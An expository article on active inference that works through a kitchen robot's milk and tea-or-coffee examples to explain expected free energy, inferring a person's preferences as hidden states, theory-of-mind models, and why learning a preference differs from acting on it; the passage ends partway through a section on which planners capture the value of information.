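# Representing a person's preferences as hidden states in an active-inference agent

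## How an active-inference agent represents goals and seeks information

Active inference is a theory of how organisms perceive, learn and act, and also a method for designing artificial agents. It grew out of neuroscience, chiefly the work of Karl Friston, and treats perceiving, learning and acting as inference in a single probabilistic model. The agent infers what is causing its observations and chooses actions by inferring which ones make its preferred outcomes likely.

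An active-inference agent represents its goals as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent that helps someone else must also estimate what that person wants, which sensors can't measure directly. Some researchers therefore treat the person's preferences as hidden states that the agent must infer, along with physical facts such as the contents of a drawer or the position of a door. The ordinary model of an agent with its own goals is needed first to understand what this approach does and what it leaves undone.

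### The four parts of the model

The standard version runs in discrete steps. At each step the world is in some hidden state, which the agent cannot observe directly. The state produces an observation, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to its next state. Engineers call this set-up a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent carries its own probabilistic account of the process, its generative model, which Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, define as a joint distribution over hidden states and the observations they cause. Four letters stand for its parts:

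- A, the likelihood, gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state.
- B, the transitions, gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action.
- C, the prior preferences, is a distribution over outcomes, with most of its mass on the outcomes the agent is to bring about.
- D, the initial beliefs, gives the probability of each hidden state before anything has happened.

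*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* uses a homely example of a hidden state that is worth checking: whether there is milk in the fridge, before anyone starts on the tea. Suppose a kitchen robot faces that question (the numbers here are invented). The hidden state is "milk" or "no milk", and D gives each 0.5. The robot can wait in front of the closed door or open it. Neither action puts milk in the fridge, so B leaves that state as it was. There are three possible observations: milk, an empty shelf, a closed door. If the robot waits, it sees the closed door for certain. If it opens the door, a poor camera reports correctly 80% of the time, so A gives the observation "milk" a probability of 0.8 when there is milk and 0.2 when there is none. (Strictly, the position of the door is a second hidden state, which the action sets.)

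### What variational free energy does in perception

Say the robot opens the door and the camera reports milk. Bayes' rule moves the belief in milk from 0.5 to 0.8. In a model this small that is the whole story, but the exact calculation requires a sum over every possible sequence of states and actions, and in a realistic model nobody can carry it out. An active-inference agent instead takes an approximate belief Q and adjusts it until it minimises the variational free energy:

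F = E_Q[ ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s) ]

Here s is the hidden state, o is the observation, and E_Q is an average under the belief Q. If the robot keeps its old belief of 0.5 after seeing milk, F is 0.916. If it changes its belief to 0.8, F falls to its minimum, 0.693. That minimum equals −ln P(o), the "surprise" of the observation, which in this literature means only how improbable the observation was under the model. Da Costa and colleagues also write F as complexity (how far the belief moved from the prior) minus accuracy (how well the belief accounts for the data). At a belief of 0.8, complexity is 0.193 and accuracy is −0.500.

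C appears nowhere in this calculation. A robot that badly wants milk and one that couldn't care less reach the same 0.8.

### Scoring what to do next

Variational free energy deals with observations that have already arrived. To choose between policies (sequences of actions) the agent needs a score for observations that haven't, and this is the expected free energy, G. Lower is better:

G(π) = − pragmatic value − information gain

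pragmatic value = E[ ln P(o | C) ]

information gain = E[ D_KL( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) ]

Both averages are taken over the observations the agent predicts under the policy π. Pragmatic value is high when C assigns high probability to the predicted observations. Information gain, also known as epistemic value, is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about hidden states. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The unit is the nat. Answering a yes-or-no question provides ln 2, or about 0.693, nats of information when both answers are equally likely.

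The robot's preference distribution C assigns probability 0.4 to seeing milk, 0.2 to seeing an empty shelf and 0.4 to seeing a closed door, so the robot mildly dislikes finding nothing.

| Action | Predicted observations | Pragmatic value | Information gain | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | closed door, 1.0 | −0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| Open, perfect camera | milk 0.5, empty shelf 0.5 | −1.263 | 0.693 | 0.570 |
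| Open, camera right 80% of the time | milk 0.5, empty shelf 0.5 | −1.263 | 0.193 | 1.070 |

Pragmatic value alone favors waiting over looking by 0.347. With a perfect camera, the robot should look instead, because looking would settle the question completely. With the poor camera, looking is worth only 0.193 nats, too little to outweigh the risk of an empty shelf, so the robot waits. The two options break even when the camera is right about 89% of the time. The 0.193 equals the complexity above because information gain is how far the agent expects, before it looks, that perception will move its beliefs.

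The table doesn't mention tea. The robot with the good camera opens the door because looking would change its beliefs, even if no later choice depends on what it sees. It is disputed whether that is a good enough reason, and *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) builds the discrete theory without expected free energy.

Finally, the agent turns the scores into choices. In the simplest scheme, the probability of choosing a policy is proportional to exp(−βG), where the precision β sets how reliably the agent picks the best-scoring policy. With the perfect camera, the robot opens the door 59% of the time when β = 1 and 80% of the time when β = 4.

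*Federated inference and belief sharing* points out that several familiar rules are special cases. If the agent would learn equally much from every available action, the actions differ only in pragmatic value, and the agent maximises expected utility, with ln P(o | C) as the utility. If C is flat, every action has the same pragmatic value, and the agent chooses the one it expects to learn most from.

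An agent can also be unsure about the model itself. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* distinguishes uncertainty about whether there is milk in the tea, which concerns a hidden state, from uncertainty about what milky tea tastes like, which concerns the entries of A. Uncertainty about A adds its own information term, often called novelty. In one simulation, a rat chooses between a maze arm with a small, certain reward and one with a large, uncertain reward whose odds it does not know. When the true odds are 50%, the rat tries the risky arm for roughly the first ten trials, becomes confident of the odds, and then switches to the safe arm. When they are 75%, it explores for a similar period and then stays with the risky arm. In both runs, the novelty term no longer favours the risky arm once the rat has learned the odds.

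### A goal in the form of a probability distribution

Most theories of choice give an agent a reward or utility for each outcome. Active inference gives it a preference distribution, C, over outcomes. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, stress that this distribution covers a range of outcomes, whereas a simple controller has a single set point. In their example, a person with a body temperature of 35°C is "surprised" in the technical sense, because C gives that temperature a low probability, and acts to get away from it. That probability determines how much the agent will do to avoid the outcome. It is not a forecast, so it would stay the same in a patient who was sure to cool down.

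The softmax function converts values into probabilities by exponentiating each outcome's value and dividing by the total, so that the results sum to one. A difference of 3 in value makes one outcome about 20 times as probable as another under C. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* applies this function to objective returns, with a parameter that sets how sharply probability depends on returns. Da Costa and colleagues require every probability in such a distribution to be strictly positive, so no outcome is infinitely bad.

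Doubling every utility leaves an agent's choices unchanged in ordinary expected-utility theory, but it can change them in active inference, because preferences and information are measured in the same unit. In the fridge example, doubling all the log-preferences (squaring the entries of C and rescaling them to sum to one) raises the pragmatic advantage of waiting from 0.347 to 0.693 nats. The perfect camera's information is worth the same amount, so the robot becomes indifferent between waiting and opening. If C is any sharper, waiting scores better than opening, however good the camera is. Whoever specifies C therefore decides both which outcomes the agent favours and how much of them it will give up to find something out.

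Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say the literature has paid hardly any attention to how to choose this distribution, and they tested several choices. Their agents had to cross a 3 × 3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right without knowing in advance what their moves did. Six of the 256 possible action sequences led to the goal. A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft goal spread it according to distance from that tile. Some agents also had "goal shaping", a separate preference distribution for every time step that worked as a list of intermediate targets. They trained ten agents for each of the four combinations, over 200 episodes.

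Agents with hard, shaped goals did best, and all ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. They also learned the least about the grid because they settled on one route. Agents without shaping made more mistakes, and their success dropped sharply around episode 50, but together they found all six routes. Without shaping, soft goals did marginally better than hard ones, but with ten agents in each group I would not draw any conclusions from that difference.

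The same experiment showed an odd effect of scoring by distributions. A sharply peaked preference is closer to a flat prediction than to one that peaks in the wrong place. Suppose C puts 0.92 on the goal tile and 0.01 on each of the other eight. A step equally likely to land on any tile diverges from C by 1.91 nats, and a step certain to land on a wrong tile diverges by 4.61. A working route that spends three steps on wrong tiles before reaching the goal totals 13.9, while four steps that could each land anywhere total 7.6. Torresan and colleagues found that, without shaping, their agents sometimes rated little-tried sequences that fail above sequences that work. The agents still mostly reached the goal, because they chose each move by its total probability across all sequences.

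### Preferences over observations and over states

Da Costa and colleagues allow preferences over either observations or hidden states. The choice matters a good deal in some settings, but not in the grid, because the agent sees its own position there.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan described a person who expects to see a hand holding a cup and has a photograph of that scene next to the real cup. The person could make the prediction come true by looking at the photograph instead of picking up the cup. Kulveit answered that such convincing fakes are rare, but he granted that brains can be fooled by them. In the rubber-hand experiments, for example, people come to treat a visible rubber hand as their own when it and their hidden real hand receive matching touches.

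An agent that prefers certain observations can be satisfied by a photograph of a cup instead of the cup, because both can produce the observations it prefers. Preferences over hidden states prevent this only to the extent that the agent's model represents the photograph and the cup as different states. Da Costa and colleagues note that the hidden states in a model may or may not exist in the outside world.

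The choice also affects curiosity. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) sets out four formulations of G from the literature and the problem of deriving them all from one definition. One of them adds risk, the divergence of predicted from preferred outcomes, to ambiguity, the average noise in the observations given the state. With preferences over observations, this is the earlier formula rearranged, and it gives the same fridge figures. The figures change if the preferences are over states. Suppose the robot prefers the state "milk" with probability 0.9. Neither action changes the milk, so risk is 0.511 nats for both. Ambiguity is zero both for leaving the door closed and for opening it with the perfect camera, so the two actions tie and the robot has no reason to look. With the poor camera, opening the door is worse than waiting by 0.500 nats.

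### Does this confuse wanting with believing?

Da Costa and colleagues write that a preference is "simply something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards". Many readers object to this because what people want can differ from what they expect.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) give the objection in full in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*. Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire. A theory with only predictions has to use one kind of state for both, but a single state cannot represent both that my hand is at my side and that I would like it around the mug. Defenders of the theory answer that the brain gives less weight to incoming sensation as the movement starts, so that the false prediction lasts until the movement makes it true. Yon and colleagues reply that people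 can monitor a reaching movement and correct it midway. They also point to addiction, where people may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it.

This criticism mainly targets the account of movement in which a prediction about the body directly drives the muscles. The discrete model keeps C separate from beliefs about the present. When the robot sees an empty shelf through the poor camera, it assigns a probability of 0.2 to milk being there, whatever C contains, and it can still prefer milk. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* makes the same distinction. It explains that some "prior beliefs" concern outcomes the agent hopes to reach, then calls them goals. Yon and colleagues recognised in 2020 that models that plan ahead could restore the distinction, but they thought no theorist had taken that step. They also held that it would weaken the theory's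 claim to unify everything under error minimisation.

Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, surveys replies to the 2020 objection. He reports that Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer argued in 2022 that the formalism already contains desire, because the more confident an agent is that an action will lead to a preferred state, the more probable the action becomes, and precision can represent the strength of the desire. Krupnik's own defence is different. He argues that the dichotomy is unnecessary and doubts that psychology needs a separate category for desire. Bradshaw, Press and Davis (2026), in *Active inference and speech motor control*, describe accounts that fuse perception and action as still under debate. Press also co-wrote the 2020 objection.

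Kulveit doesn't fully agree with either camp. He thinks "fixed priors", the usual term for built-in goals, is a very unfortunate choice because priors normally change with evidence and these don't. He also thinks that without such goals, an active-inference system would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. But he believes human brains really do blur wishes and expectations, and he predicts that people should therefore engage in wishful thinking by default, for instance by mistaking strangers for the friend they hope to meet.

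For a designed agent, the objection is mostly about vocabulary, provided the designer keeps C out of perception. Preferences still affect one set of beliefs, the agent's expectations about its own actions. A robot with a stronger preference for milk assigns a higher probability to opening the fridge, and therefore to seeing milk a moment later. But the probability it assigns to milk being in the fridge stays at 0.5 until it looks.

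## Treating another person's preferences as hidden states

People's choices are evidence of what they want. A robot that makes drinks for someone else can therefore treat what that person wants as a hidden state, z, much as it does the milk. This state makes some observations more likely than others.

### The preference state and its likelihood

Suppose the person wants either tea or coffee, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The hidden state is a pair (s, z), where s is the state of the kitchen and z is the person's preference. The designer has to supply an initial belief about z, a rule for how z changes over time, and a likelihood that connects z to something the robot can observe, such as the drink the person picks.

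To get that likelihood, the model treats the person as another active-inference agent. Someone who wants tea has a preference distribution C_z that favours tea. They score each action a by an expected free energy of their own, G_z(a), and choose by the softmax rule:

P(a | z) = exp(−β G_z(a)) / Σ_a′ exp(−β G_z(a′))

Suppose C_z assigns probability 0.8 to the drink the person wants and 0.2 to the other. Both drinks are in plain view, so the person learns nothing by choosing and only pragmatic value counts. For someone who wants tea, G_z is then 0.223 for taking tea and 1.609 for taking coffee. They take tea 80% of the time with a precision of β = 1, 94% with β = 2, and 67% with β = 0.5. At β = 0 they pick at random, so the robot can't learn which drink they prefer by watching them choose.

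Bayes' rule runs the calculation backwards, from the choice to the want:

P(z | a) ∝ P(a | z) P(z)

After one tea choice at β = 1, the robot's belief in "wants tea" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A tea lover picks tea twice with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and a coffee lover does so with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so after two tea choices the belief is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If the person then takes coffee, the belief drops back to 0.8, because one coffee choice cancels one tea choice. The robot can treat the coffee choice as an ordinary lapse.

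The robot's own expected free energy needs no new term, because its information gain now includes what the robot expects to learn about z. Before the first choice, the expected information gain from watching the person pick a drink is 0.193 nats, the same as from looking into the fridge with the poor camera, which was also right 80% of the time. After two tea choices, the expected gain from watching a third choice is only 0.045 nats.

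This way of reading behaviour predates its use in active inference. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set it out in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), where they inferred the goals of figures moving through simple mazes. Inverse planning works backwards from actions to the wants behind them. The active-inference version keeps their likelihood but replaces reward with expected free energy.

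Inferences about a person's preferences can change depending on whether the observer models the person as a planner that maximizes only reward or as one that also values information. Suppose someone opens an unmarked tin. The first kind of planner would open it if the contents could affect a later choice, whereas the second might open it anyway. An observer who assumes the first kind will therefore treat opening the tin as stronger evidence of a preference than an observer who assumes the second.

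Plain choices between drinks also don't show how strongly the person feels. Someone with milder preferences, 2/3 for tea and 1/3 for coffee, and a precision β of 2 would also take tea 80% of the time, because the choice depends only on the product of β and the difference in log-preference. The two people would behave differently when there was something to find out, because β, unlike C_z, also multiplies information gain.

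The robot's belief of 0.94 depends on its assumption that the person takes the drink they want 80% of the time. If the true rate is 60%, two tea choices justify a belief of only 0.69.

### Wants that last and wants that change

The simplest rule for z is that it never changes. Evidence then accumulates without limit. After ten tea choices in a row, the belief in "wants tea" is 0.999999, and the person would have to choose coffee ten times in a row to bring it back to 0.5. This assumption may suit a lifelong dislike of coffee, but it doesn't suit what someone feels like drinking on a particular morning.

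Suppose instead that z has a 10% chance of switching between one choice and the next. Two tea choices now take the belief to 0.92 rather than 0.94, and no run of tea choices takes it above about 0.96. Two coffee choices after a long run of tea choices bring it down to 0.28. The robot is slightly less certain but notices a change of mind much sooner.

In *Resonating Minds* (Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp, 2021), software agents cook together in a version of the video game Overcooked, and each has to notice quickly when its partner starts on a different soup. Instead of modelling the switching, each agent flattens its belief about which soup its partner is making by passing it through a softmax after every update. With two possible soups and the paper's settings, this keeps the probability of either soup below about 0.88.

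A designer could also store the person's taste as a parameter, a fixed number in the model that the robot learns slowly, usually by counting choices. If the count starts with one imaginary choice of each drink, two real tea choices give an estimate of 3/4 for the probability that this person takes tea. The model with an unchanging z gives a probability of 0.76 for tea next time, so the two predictions hardly differ at this stage.

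After ten tea choices, the counts give a 0.92 probability that the person will choose tea next. The state model stays at 0.80 because it allows for only two kinds of people, and both choose the drink they don't prefer one time in five. If the person then chooses coffee twice, the counts still give tea 0.79, while the state model, which lets preferences drift, already favors coffee. Counts are better suited to a settled trait and a hidden state to a current wish, so a designer can use both, for instance by using the counts to set the robot's starting belief about z each morning.

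Curiosity about the person enters the score through the information gain if the agent models their preferences as hidden states, and through the novelty term if it models them as parameters.

Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, combine fast and slow updating in one agent. Their agents play repeated games in which each player either cooperates or defects. Every player holds a separate hidden state for each opponent's current tendency to cooperate and updates it after every round. The transition matrix B encodes how those tendencies respond to the player's own moves, and the player revises it only every 18 to 30 rounds.

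### Simulating the other with the agent's own model

To compute G_z, the robot needs a model of how the person sees the kitchen, what they think their actions will do, and how they plan. It can run a second copy of the model it uses for its own perception, action and planning, with a different preference distribution and a different position in the room. Writing a separate model from scratch would be a lot more work. Psychologists have a similar account of how people understand each other, called simulation theory.

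Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2021) build directly on it in *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness*. Their Projective Consciousness Model gives an agent a three-dimensional view of the world in perspective, in which nearer things look larger and matter more. The agent assumes that others run the same algorithm but have different beliefs, preferences and viewpoints. To predict what someone will do, it works out how the scene looks from their position and what it would do there if it had their preferences.

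In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) write this step out in full for discrete models. The agent predicts the other agent's next action with a softmax over the other's expected free energy, computed from the other's preferences. This is the likelihood given above with β fixed at 1. For each action the other might take, the agent updates its own beliefs about the world, scores its own options, and predicts what each agent would then observe. It repeats this for each step it plans ahead and averages over the other's possible actions. The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the agent prunes the unlikely ones. A model of empathy by Albarracin and colleagues also gives the other's simulated outcomes a weight in the agent's own score.

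Pöppel and colleagues found the full softmax too slow for a live game. Their agent works out only what it would do itself if it had a given goal, and assumes that its partner will do the same with a probability of 0.9. In the drinks example, an agent with that setting would assign a probability of 0.99 to a preference for tea after two tea choices. The shortcut relies heavily on the partner being similar to the agent, so a cook who makes tomato soup in an unusual way will look like one making onion soup.

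Nobody has yet tested that reliance under difficult conditions in these models. In every simulation described here, the other party is a program similar in design to the one modelling it, and none of the studies includes a human partner.

### Why the person's beliefs need a state of their own

The tea is in the left tin and the coffee is in the right one. While the person is out of the room, someone swaps the contents. The person comes back and opens the left tin.

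If the robot runs its copy with its own knowledge of the kitchen, it sees someone going for coffee and lowers its belief in "wants tea" from 0.5 to 0.2. If it remembers that the person missed the swap, it sees someone going for tea and raises the belief to 0.8. The same action supports opposite conclusions, and the robot can only get it right by representing what the person believes separately from what is true. The likelihood becomes P(a | z, b), where b is the person's belief about the tins. (A robot with no idea whether the person saw the swap stays at 0.5, since the action fits both wants equally well.)

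Pitliya and colleagues therefore give the agent four sets of beliefs. Two are about itself and the world. The other two are about where the other agent is and what that agent believes about the world. The agent can combine these sets in different ways to make different predictions. For example, if the robot combines the person's position in front of the left-hand tin with its own knowledge, it predicts what the person will actually see, which is coffee. If it uses what it thinks the person believes instead, it predicts what they expect to see, which is tea.

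Developmental psychologists use the Sally-Anne task to test whether children can represent another person's false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who can represent Sally's false belief say that she will look in the basket. Rudrauf and colleagues built a nonverbal version with two simulated robots and two cubes that look alike. Both robots like the same cube, but the first also wants to keep away from the second, which it expects to find at that cube. Halfway through, the cubes swap places, and in one condition the second robot is facing away when they do.

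Each condition ran 100 times from different starting positions. When both robots saw the swap, the first stayed away from the cube it liked. When the second robot missed the swap, the first went to the cube because it expected the second to go to the wrong place. The preferences were the same in both conditions, so the difference in behavior comes entirely from the belief that the first robot attributes to the second.

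### What published models infer and what they take as given

Models described as "theory of mind" infer quite different things. In a second paper on the Projective Consciousness Model, *Combining the Projective Consciousness Model and Virtual Humans for immersive psychological research* (Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, 2021), an agent infers another agent's order of theory of mind. The order is 0 if the other agent chooses without predicting anyone else's moves and 1 if it predicts them before choosing.

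| Model | What the agent infers about the other | What it takes as given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rudrauf and colleagues, robots and cubes | how much it likes each object | that its expression shows its true feelings |
| Pöppel and colleagues | which soup it is making, and its next step | recipes, and that it acts as the agent would |
| Rudrauf and colleagues, virtual humans | whether it predicts others' moves (order 0 or 1) | its preferences |
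| Ruiz-Serra and colleagues | its tendency to cooperate | that it makes the move it intends |
| Pitliya and colleagues | what it believes about the world | its goals |

None of the five studies combines all the parts of the drinks example. Pitliya and colleagues use the softmax over expected free energy, but their agents already know the other's goals. Pöppel and colleagues infer goals by Bayes' rule, but with a simpler likelihood. Only the robots with the cubes estimate lasting likes and dislikes, and they don't use Bayes' rule to do it.

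#### Reading likes from a face

Each robot starts with an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much the other robot likes an object, where 0.5 is neutral. When the other robot shows an emotion while facing the object, the estimate moves part of the way towards a target that depends on the emotion. How far it moves depends on how clearly the observing robot can see the other robot, and how clearly the other robot can see the object. With the paper's settings, a half-strength positive expression and a combined certainty of 0.5 raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.73. A second such observation raises it to 0.84. Weak expressions have very little effect.

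Rudrauf and colleagues chose this rule to save computation, but it keeps only one number, with no measure of uncertainty. A robot that has seen one smile may therefore hold the same value of 0.7 as a robot that has seen twenty, and treat it the same way. The rule also depends on the robots always showing what they feel, and they can't smile to be polite.

The simulations don't test the rule very hard either. In all three situations where the first robot models the second, it starts with the correct values for how much the second likes each cube. In the joint attention situation, a robot that ignored its partner's view stayed with its own favourite cube, while a robot that took it into account ended up at the partner's favourite, with both of them looking at it. But that version also let the partner's likes change the robot's own preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of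 knowing what the partner likes from the effect of coming to like it too.

In another situation, the first robot wrongly believed that the second disliked it, when the second was indifferent. The more weight this belief had, the less the first robot approached its favourite cube. It kept furthest away when it also believed that the other was always watching. Rudrauf and colleagues offer this as a toy model of social anxiety. More generally, an agent acts on a mistaken belief about another's preferences just as readily as on a correct one.

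#### Inferring a partner's current goal

Pöppel and colleagues tested whether inferring a partner's goals helps a team. Two agents filled orders for onion and tomato soup in five kitchens, over 20 episodes of 400 steps each. Each agent had a setting between 0 and 1 that controlled how far its goals moved towards those it inferred in its partner.

When both agents could see the orders, leaning towards the inferred goal helped very little in the roomier kitchens. In the one where the cooks had separate areas and shared two pots, the average score rose from 268.5 to 270.5, an increase smaller than the standard error of either figure. When one agent couldn't see the orders and wasn't influenced by its partner, the team's score fell. When the uninformed agent leaned towards the goal it inferred, the score recovered in four of the five kitchens, often to nearly the level of two informed agents.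 The exception was the kitchen where one cook had all the ingredients and the other had all the pots.

The best settings came from a search over every pair of values in steps of 0.1, so the recovered scores are probably slightly inflated. The pattern still makes sense, because inferring a partner's goal helps when the partner knows something that the agent doesn't. It can also hurt performance, since teams did much worse when both agents had settings above 0.6 and each was following the other.

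#### Inferring how the other reasons

The virtual humans compete for two coffee machines on opposite sides of a building. Both slightly prefer the first machine (0.60 against 0.55), and both strongly dislike running into each other. An agent that doesn't think about the other goes to the first machine, so an agent that expects the other to do this goes to the second. An agent that can reason one level further has to decide which of these two kinds of agent it is facing.

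On the first trial, the subject sometimes assumed the wrong kind and met the other agent at the machine. It then compared the other's actual position with the position predicted under each hypothesis, and kept the hypothesis that came closer. On the second trial it found a machine to itself, whichever kind the other was. The subject switches completely after a single observation, which works because its predictions are otherwise perfect. Rudrauf and colleagues point out that they are perfect because the two agents have identical preferences and each knows it. A real person might have gone to the second machine to avoid someone or because they preferred its coffee.

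#### Inferring a tendency to cooperate

In the games of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, each player infers how likely an opponent is to cooperate. This hidden state looks like a preference but isn't one, because players know only their own payoffs and don't infer anyone else's.

One of their runs shows why the difference matters. Two players spent 500 rounds on Chicken, a game in which each does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and both do badly if both defect. One player settled on defecting and the other on cooperating. The payoffs then changed over ten rounds to those of the Stag Hunt, where both do best if both cooperate. The former defector, expecting its partner to cooperate, started to cooperate, while the partner, expecting defection, started to defect. For a while neither could predict the other, but eventually both cooperated.

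The partner had been cooperating in Chicken because that was the best reply to a defector under that game's payoffs. The cooperation should have stopped when the payoffs changed, but the first player had recorded it as a tendency and still expected it in the new game. A player that represented its partner's preferences as a hidden state could have recalculated what the partner would do, provided it knew how much the partner valued the new outcomes. A robot that only knows "this person takes the left-hand tin" has the same problem when the tins move.

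With three players, all three ended up cooperating when two hunters were enough to catch the stag, and none did when all three were needed (50 runs of each version). Playing the easier version first moved the group towards cooperation in the harder one, so expectations carried over from an earlier game can also help players cooperate.

#### Starting from known goals

Pitliya and colleagues set aside the question of preferences to focus on beliefs. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (2021), by Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, also gives agents their partners' desires in advance.

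In the first test by Pitliya and colleagues, two agents at opposite corners of a 3 × 3 grid must swap places. The shortest route for both runs through the centre, and if they collide they stay stuck permanently. Two ordinary agents collided there, but when one agent modelled the other, it predicted the other's move to the centre and went around. In the second test, both agents know of one apple in a corner of the grid, and other apples may appear elsewhere. Two ordinary agents went for the same apple, and one got none. An agent that modelled its rival left the known apple to it, searched another square and found an apple there.

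These are single illustrated runs, and Pitliya and colleagues leave statistics over many runs to future work. The comparison in the grid also somewhat favors the new method, because the ordinary agents assume that the other agent moves at random among its legal moves, so they make no real forecast. An agent with a simple rule such as "the other is heading for that corner" might have avoided the collision just as well.

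The agent relies heavily on knowing the other agent's goal. Without that knowledge, it couldn't tell where the other agent was heading from a step towards the centre of a small grid, because that move would suit several destinations. Pitliya and colleagues propose that later versions should learn other agents' preferences during the interaction, perhaps by counting, which would make those preferences slowly learned parameters rather than hidden states.

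## Why learning a preference is not the same as acting on it

A robot can be nearly certain that someone wants tea and still have no reason to bring it. Its belief about the preference state z comes from perception, while the score it gives to serving tea depends on its own preferences, C, and nothing in the model so far connects the two. The person's preference distribution, C_z, appears in the robot's model only inside a likelihood, where it helps predict which drink the person will pick up.

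Information gain makes this gap easy to miss, because it leads the robot to ask about the person anyway. Put the robot's belief in "wants tea" back at 0.5, and let it ask a question that the person answers correctly 90% of the time. Before the question, the robot's uncertainty about z is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Afterwards its belief is 0.9 in one drink or the other, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats:

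information gain = ln 2 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats

C does not affect expected information gain, just as it does not affect perception. A robot that wants to please the person and one that only wants a clean counter both expect to gain 0.368 nats from asking, and both will ask if the penalty for asking is smaller than that and no other observation offers more information. Either robot would ask the person before checking the fridge with the poor camera, which gains 0.193 nats, but would check the fridge first with the perfect camera, which gains 0.693 nats.

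Suppose C does not depend on what the person wants and gives serving tea and serving coffee the same score. The robot asks and becomes 90% sure of what the person wants, but the two drinks still score the same, so it picks one at random. The person gets the right drink half the time, as often as if the robot had never asked.

### Expected free energy without preferences

In the extreme case, an agent with a flat C chooses whatever it expects to learn most from. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as the rule of optimal Bayesian design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing the most informative experiment. The rule works for a scientist who hands the results to someone else, but it isn't enough for an agent that has to act on the results itself.

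In one simulation, a mouse starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze with cheese in either the left or the right arm. A cue in the lower arm shows which arm has the cheese. The mouse has two moves and can't leave the left or right arm once it has entered. Over 50 trials, the mouse that minimised the full expected free energy always read the cue and then went to the cheese. The mouse that maximised only information gain also read the cue, but then stayed there or went back to the middle, because it had no reason to get the cheese even though it knew where it was.

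Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, ran a similar test on the Tiger problem, a standard exercise in which an agent must choose between two doors, one with a tiger behind it. The agent can first listen as often as it likes, with a small penalty each time, and it hears correctly with probability 0.85. When they removed reward from the agent's score and left information gain, the agent gathered information but then chose the right door 50.1% of the time, about what guessing would give. In a version with four options it was right 25.1% of the time, which is also about chance.

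Assigning a high probability to "this person wants tea" does not give an agent the goal of serving tea, even though active inference also writes goals as probabilities. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) shows that the line between the two kinds of quantity is flexible. A designer can rewrite returns (the values an agent assigns to outcomes) as log-probabilities, and can even change an agent's probabilities and returns together without changing any of its choices. But each of these descriptions still has two ingredients. The robot's 0.9 is a probability that z is "tea". For serving tea to score better than serving coffee, C must also favour the outcome in which the drink matches z, and no amount of evidence about z will put that into C.

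### What a tie is worth

So the designer has to put it there. Tied preferences are prior preferences of the agent that depend on the person's inferred preferences. In the simplest version, the robot prefers a satisfied person to a dissatisfied one by 3 nats. Setting the log-preference for a satisfied person to zero (only the difference matters), the tie is

ln C = 0 if the drink served matches z, and −3 if it doesn't

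To keep the sums simple, assume that the robot leaves before the first sip, so serving a drink teaches it nothing about z.

If the robot serves at once, either drink has an even chance of being wrong, so the expected pragmatic value is 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5. If it asks first and serves the drink named in the answer, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the expected pragmatic value is 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. Asking first therefore raises the expected pragmatic value by 1.2 nats, before subtracting any penalty for the question.

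That 1.2 is the value of information, a term from decision analysis. Adapting work by Howard in the 1960s, Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, defines it as the expected value of the best choice made after an observation minus the expected value of the best choice made without it. A perfectly reliable answer would be worth 1.5 nats here, so the 90% answer provides four fifths of the possible gain. For two drinks with even starting odds, a result of Cooper and Velasquez gives the general formula: an answer that is correct with probability p is worth (p − ½) times the difference in preference between success and failure.

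The 1.2 nats measure how much the answer is worth to the robot, and the 0.368 nats measure how much information the robot gains from it. If the robot cared a tenth as much about the person, with a difference of 0.3 nats, the answer would be worth only 0.12 nats, but the information gain would still be 0.368 nats. Whenever the difference is below 0.92 nats, curiosity is the robot's main reason for asking. Someone who saw the robot ask a lot of questions could therefore easily overestimate how much it cared about the answers.

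Information gain limits how much an observation can improve later decisions, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement. Wei proves that the improvement can't exceed a multiple of the square root of twice the information gain, so an answer that teaches the robot nothing can't help it decide. With a single decision left and 3 nats at stake, the limit is 3 × √(2 × 0.368), or about 2.6 nats, well above 1.2. The robot whose C ignores the person gains 0.368 nats, but its decisions don't improve.

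### Which planners see the 1.2 nats

A tie won't necessarily make the robot ask. The 1.2 nats exist only because the drink the robot serves will depend on the answer, and many planners don't account for this.

Standard active inference scores policies, which are fixed sequences of actions. So the robot compares "serve tea", "serve coffee", "ask, then serve tea" and "ask, then serve coffee", but not "ask, then serve whatever they say". Each of these four policies ends with the right drink half the time, so each has a pragmatic value of −1.5, and asking appears to add nothing.

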